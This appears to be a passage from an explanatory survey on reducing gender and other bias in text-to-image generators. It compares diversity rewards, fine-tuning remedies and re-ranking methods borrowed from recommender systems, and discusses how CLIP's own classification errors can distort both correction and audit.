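An ordinary reward scores one picture at a time, so it cannot specify a mix of men and women across pictures. Rewarding each picture of a male nurse would push the generator until it drew only men. A diversity reward scores a group of pictures together. Suppose the target is half men, and the generator draws nine female nurses and one male nurse, which is 40 percentage points from the target. Without the picture of the man, the gap would be 50 points, so that picture reduces the gap by 10. Without one of the pictures of women, the gap would be about 39 points, so each of those pictures increases it by about one. Training on these contributions makes pictures of men more likely until the mix is even.

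*Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to set the strength of the correction for each group, but this converged slowly and gave worse results than repeatedly adjusting the strengths to match the target mix. Later methods use reinforcement learning to fine-tune generators for variety. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) aims to keep generators from collapsing into near-identical pictures, and *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) targets representative variety.

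The measured results come mostly from fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues (2024) train the generator directly on the distance between its mix and the target. Kim, Kim and Baik compared their method and several others on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the same six occupations:

| Remedy | Gender imbalance (0 is equal) | Prompt match (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
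|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 29.3 | 275 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 | 28.8 | 270 |
| ENTIGEN's instruction in the prompt | 0.46 | 28.6 | 264 |
| *Balancing Act* | 0.41 | 29.3 | 272 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.38 | 29.3 | 278 |
| *LightFair* | 0.30 | 30.6 | 234 |
| Text Embedding Steering | 0.09 | 28.7 | 253 |

The inventors of Text Embedding Steering ran this comparison, and other tests give different results. In the figures that d'Audiffret and colleagues collected for the same generator, Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning cut the gender gap from 0.56 to 0.05 but raised the FID from 120 to 162 and left the age gap unchanged. The two comparisons use different prompts, measures and reference pictures, so neither gives a reliable ranking of the remedies.

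### CLIP as the judge

Several of these remedies use a contrastive model to classify the people in a picture, so the model's errors affect the correction. If CLIP made the same mistakes as the imaginary labeler that takes one woman in ten for a man, adjusting a batch until CLIP counted 50% women would produce about 56%, and an audit that also used CLIP would still measure 50%.

Text Embedding Steering reduces this problem in its first stage, because it ranks the previews and splits the list in half. A lean toward "male" that is the same for every picture doesn't change the ranking, though errors that depend on the surroundings, such as a hard hat, still do. In the later steps, the system changes the picture to fit CLIP's classification, which it could do by adding a tie or removing jewelry. The pictures might then show equal numbers of men and women, but in more stereotyped clothes. Kim,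 Kim and Baik measure the results with a separate face classifier, so their gains don't come only from a change in CLIP's output, but this classifier doesn't detect changes in clothes.

A different classifier helps only if its errors are small or known. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) found considerable measurement errors even with highly accurate classifiers. By correcting for the classifier's known mistakes, they reduced the measurement error for gender on one face generator from 4.98% to 0.62%.

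### Remedies from recommender systems

Recommender researchers faced the same choice of target and often settled on the user's own history. The Netflix researcher Harald Steck gave the standard example, which *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) repeats. A user watches romance films 70% of the time and action films 30%. Ranking by likelihood alone may fill the list with romance, while a *calibrated* list has 70% romance and 30% action.

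According to *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), most methods follow Steck in re-ranking an ordinary list. The system picks the items that maximize

(1 − λ) × total score − λ × distance between the target shares and the list's shares

where λ sets how much calibration counts. In image generation, this would replace best-of-N. Suppose a generator draws ten nurses for one prompt. The seven women score 0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.31, 0.29, 0.27 and 0.25, and the three men score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24. Best-of-10 keeps the woman with 0.34. If the service shows four pictures, the choice depends on the rule:

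| Rule for keeping four of ten | Pictures kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 4 women | 0.325 |
| Calibrated to the generator's 70–30 mix | 3 women, 1 man | 0.323 |
| Calibrated to equal shares | 2 women, 2 men | 0.313 |

A service that shows one picture at a time could first pick the person's sex at random according to the target shares, then keep the best-scoring picture of that sex. Ranking would then improve the picture without changing the shares of men and women shown. But this works only if the batch includes a picture of the chosen sex. If only 2% of the generator's nurses are men, 82% of batches of ten contain no man.

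Calibration need not reduce usefulness. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* models a user who can watch only one of the suggested films, and in one simple case the most useful list is exactly calibrated. A second film of the same genre adds little if the user already has a good one. People who ask for four images and use one are in a similar position, so a varied set may serve them better than the four highest-scoring images.

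*Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) calibrates each list to how often the user picks popular or obscure items. Image services rarely have such a history to calibrate to, and the method has no direct counterpart for someone who types a single prompt. The nearest equivalent is the proportions that users set in Varif.ai and *Who Defines Fairness?*, though neither system infers them from earlier choices.

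Re-ranking for variety has carried over to images. One common method, the determinantal point process, scores a set of pictures by the determinant of a matrix that combines their relevance with their similarity to one another. *MS-DPPs* (2025) applies it to image search. For two pictures with relevance r₁ and r₂ and similarity s, the score is r₁²r₂²(1 − s²). Two pictures with r = 1 and s = 0.9 score 0.19. Replacing one with a less relevant but less similar picture, with r = 0.8 and s = 0.3, raises the score to 0.58.

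*Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) selects generated pictures on the same principle, scoring both quality and difference, and drops weak candidates before they are finished to save computation. By default, it starts with 64 candidates and uses CLIP to measure prompt match and another model, DINO, to measure difference, according to *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026). *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a simpler rule that keeps the four least similar of 20 pictures by their CLIP vectors. The rule starts with the picture least like the rest and doesn't score quality, so it could favor a botched one. With either method, the chosen pictures may differ in background or camera angle and still all show the same kind of person.

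Upweighting rare items can be adapted to image generators, in training or in sampling. OpenAI reweighted DALL-E 2's training data, but only to offset the effects of a filter. *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (2024) steers Stable Diffusion 2.1 toward pictures it would rarely produce, and the results contained more unusual features. A rare picture doesn't necessarily show an underrepresented group, though, since an elaborate painting of a male CEO is also rare. In recommendation and search, the logQ correction and query-bank normalization correct scores in different ways for an item's overall advantage. The studies here don't apply such corrections to ranking generated pictures, where they might reduce CLIP's bias toward men.

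Recommender systems can also show too few popular items. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) note in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that lists full of obscure items can leave users dissatisfied and that a few familiar ones build trust. Very few of the 123 papers they reviewed tested a remedy on real users. Tests of remedies for image generators similarly rely heavily on classifiers and quality scores rather than users. An exception is a controlled study in which Varif.ai helped 20 people get the variety they wanted more effectively than writing prompts themselves or using tools that diversify prompts automatically.
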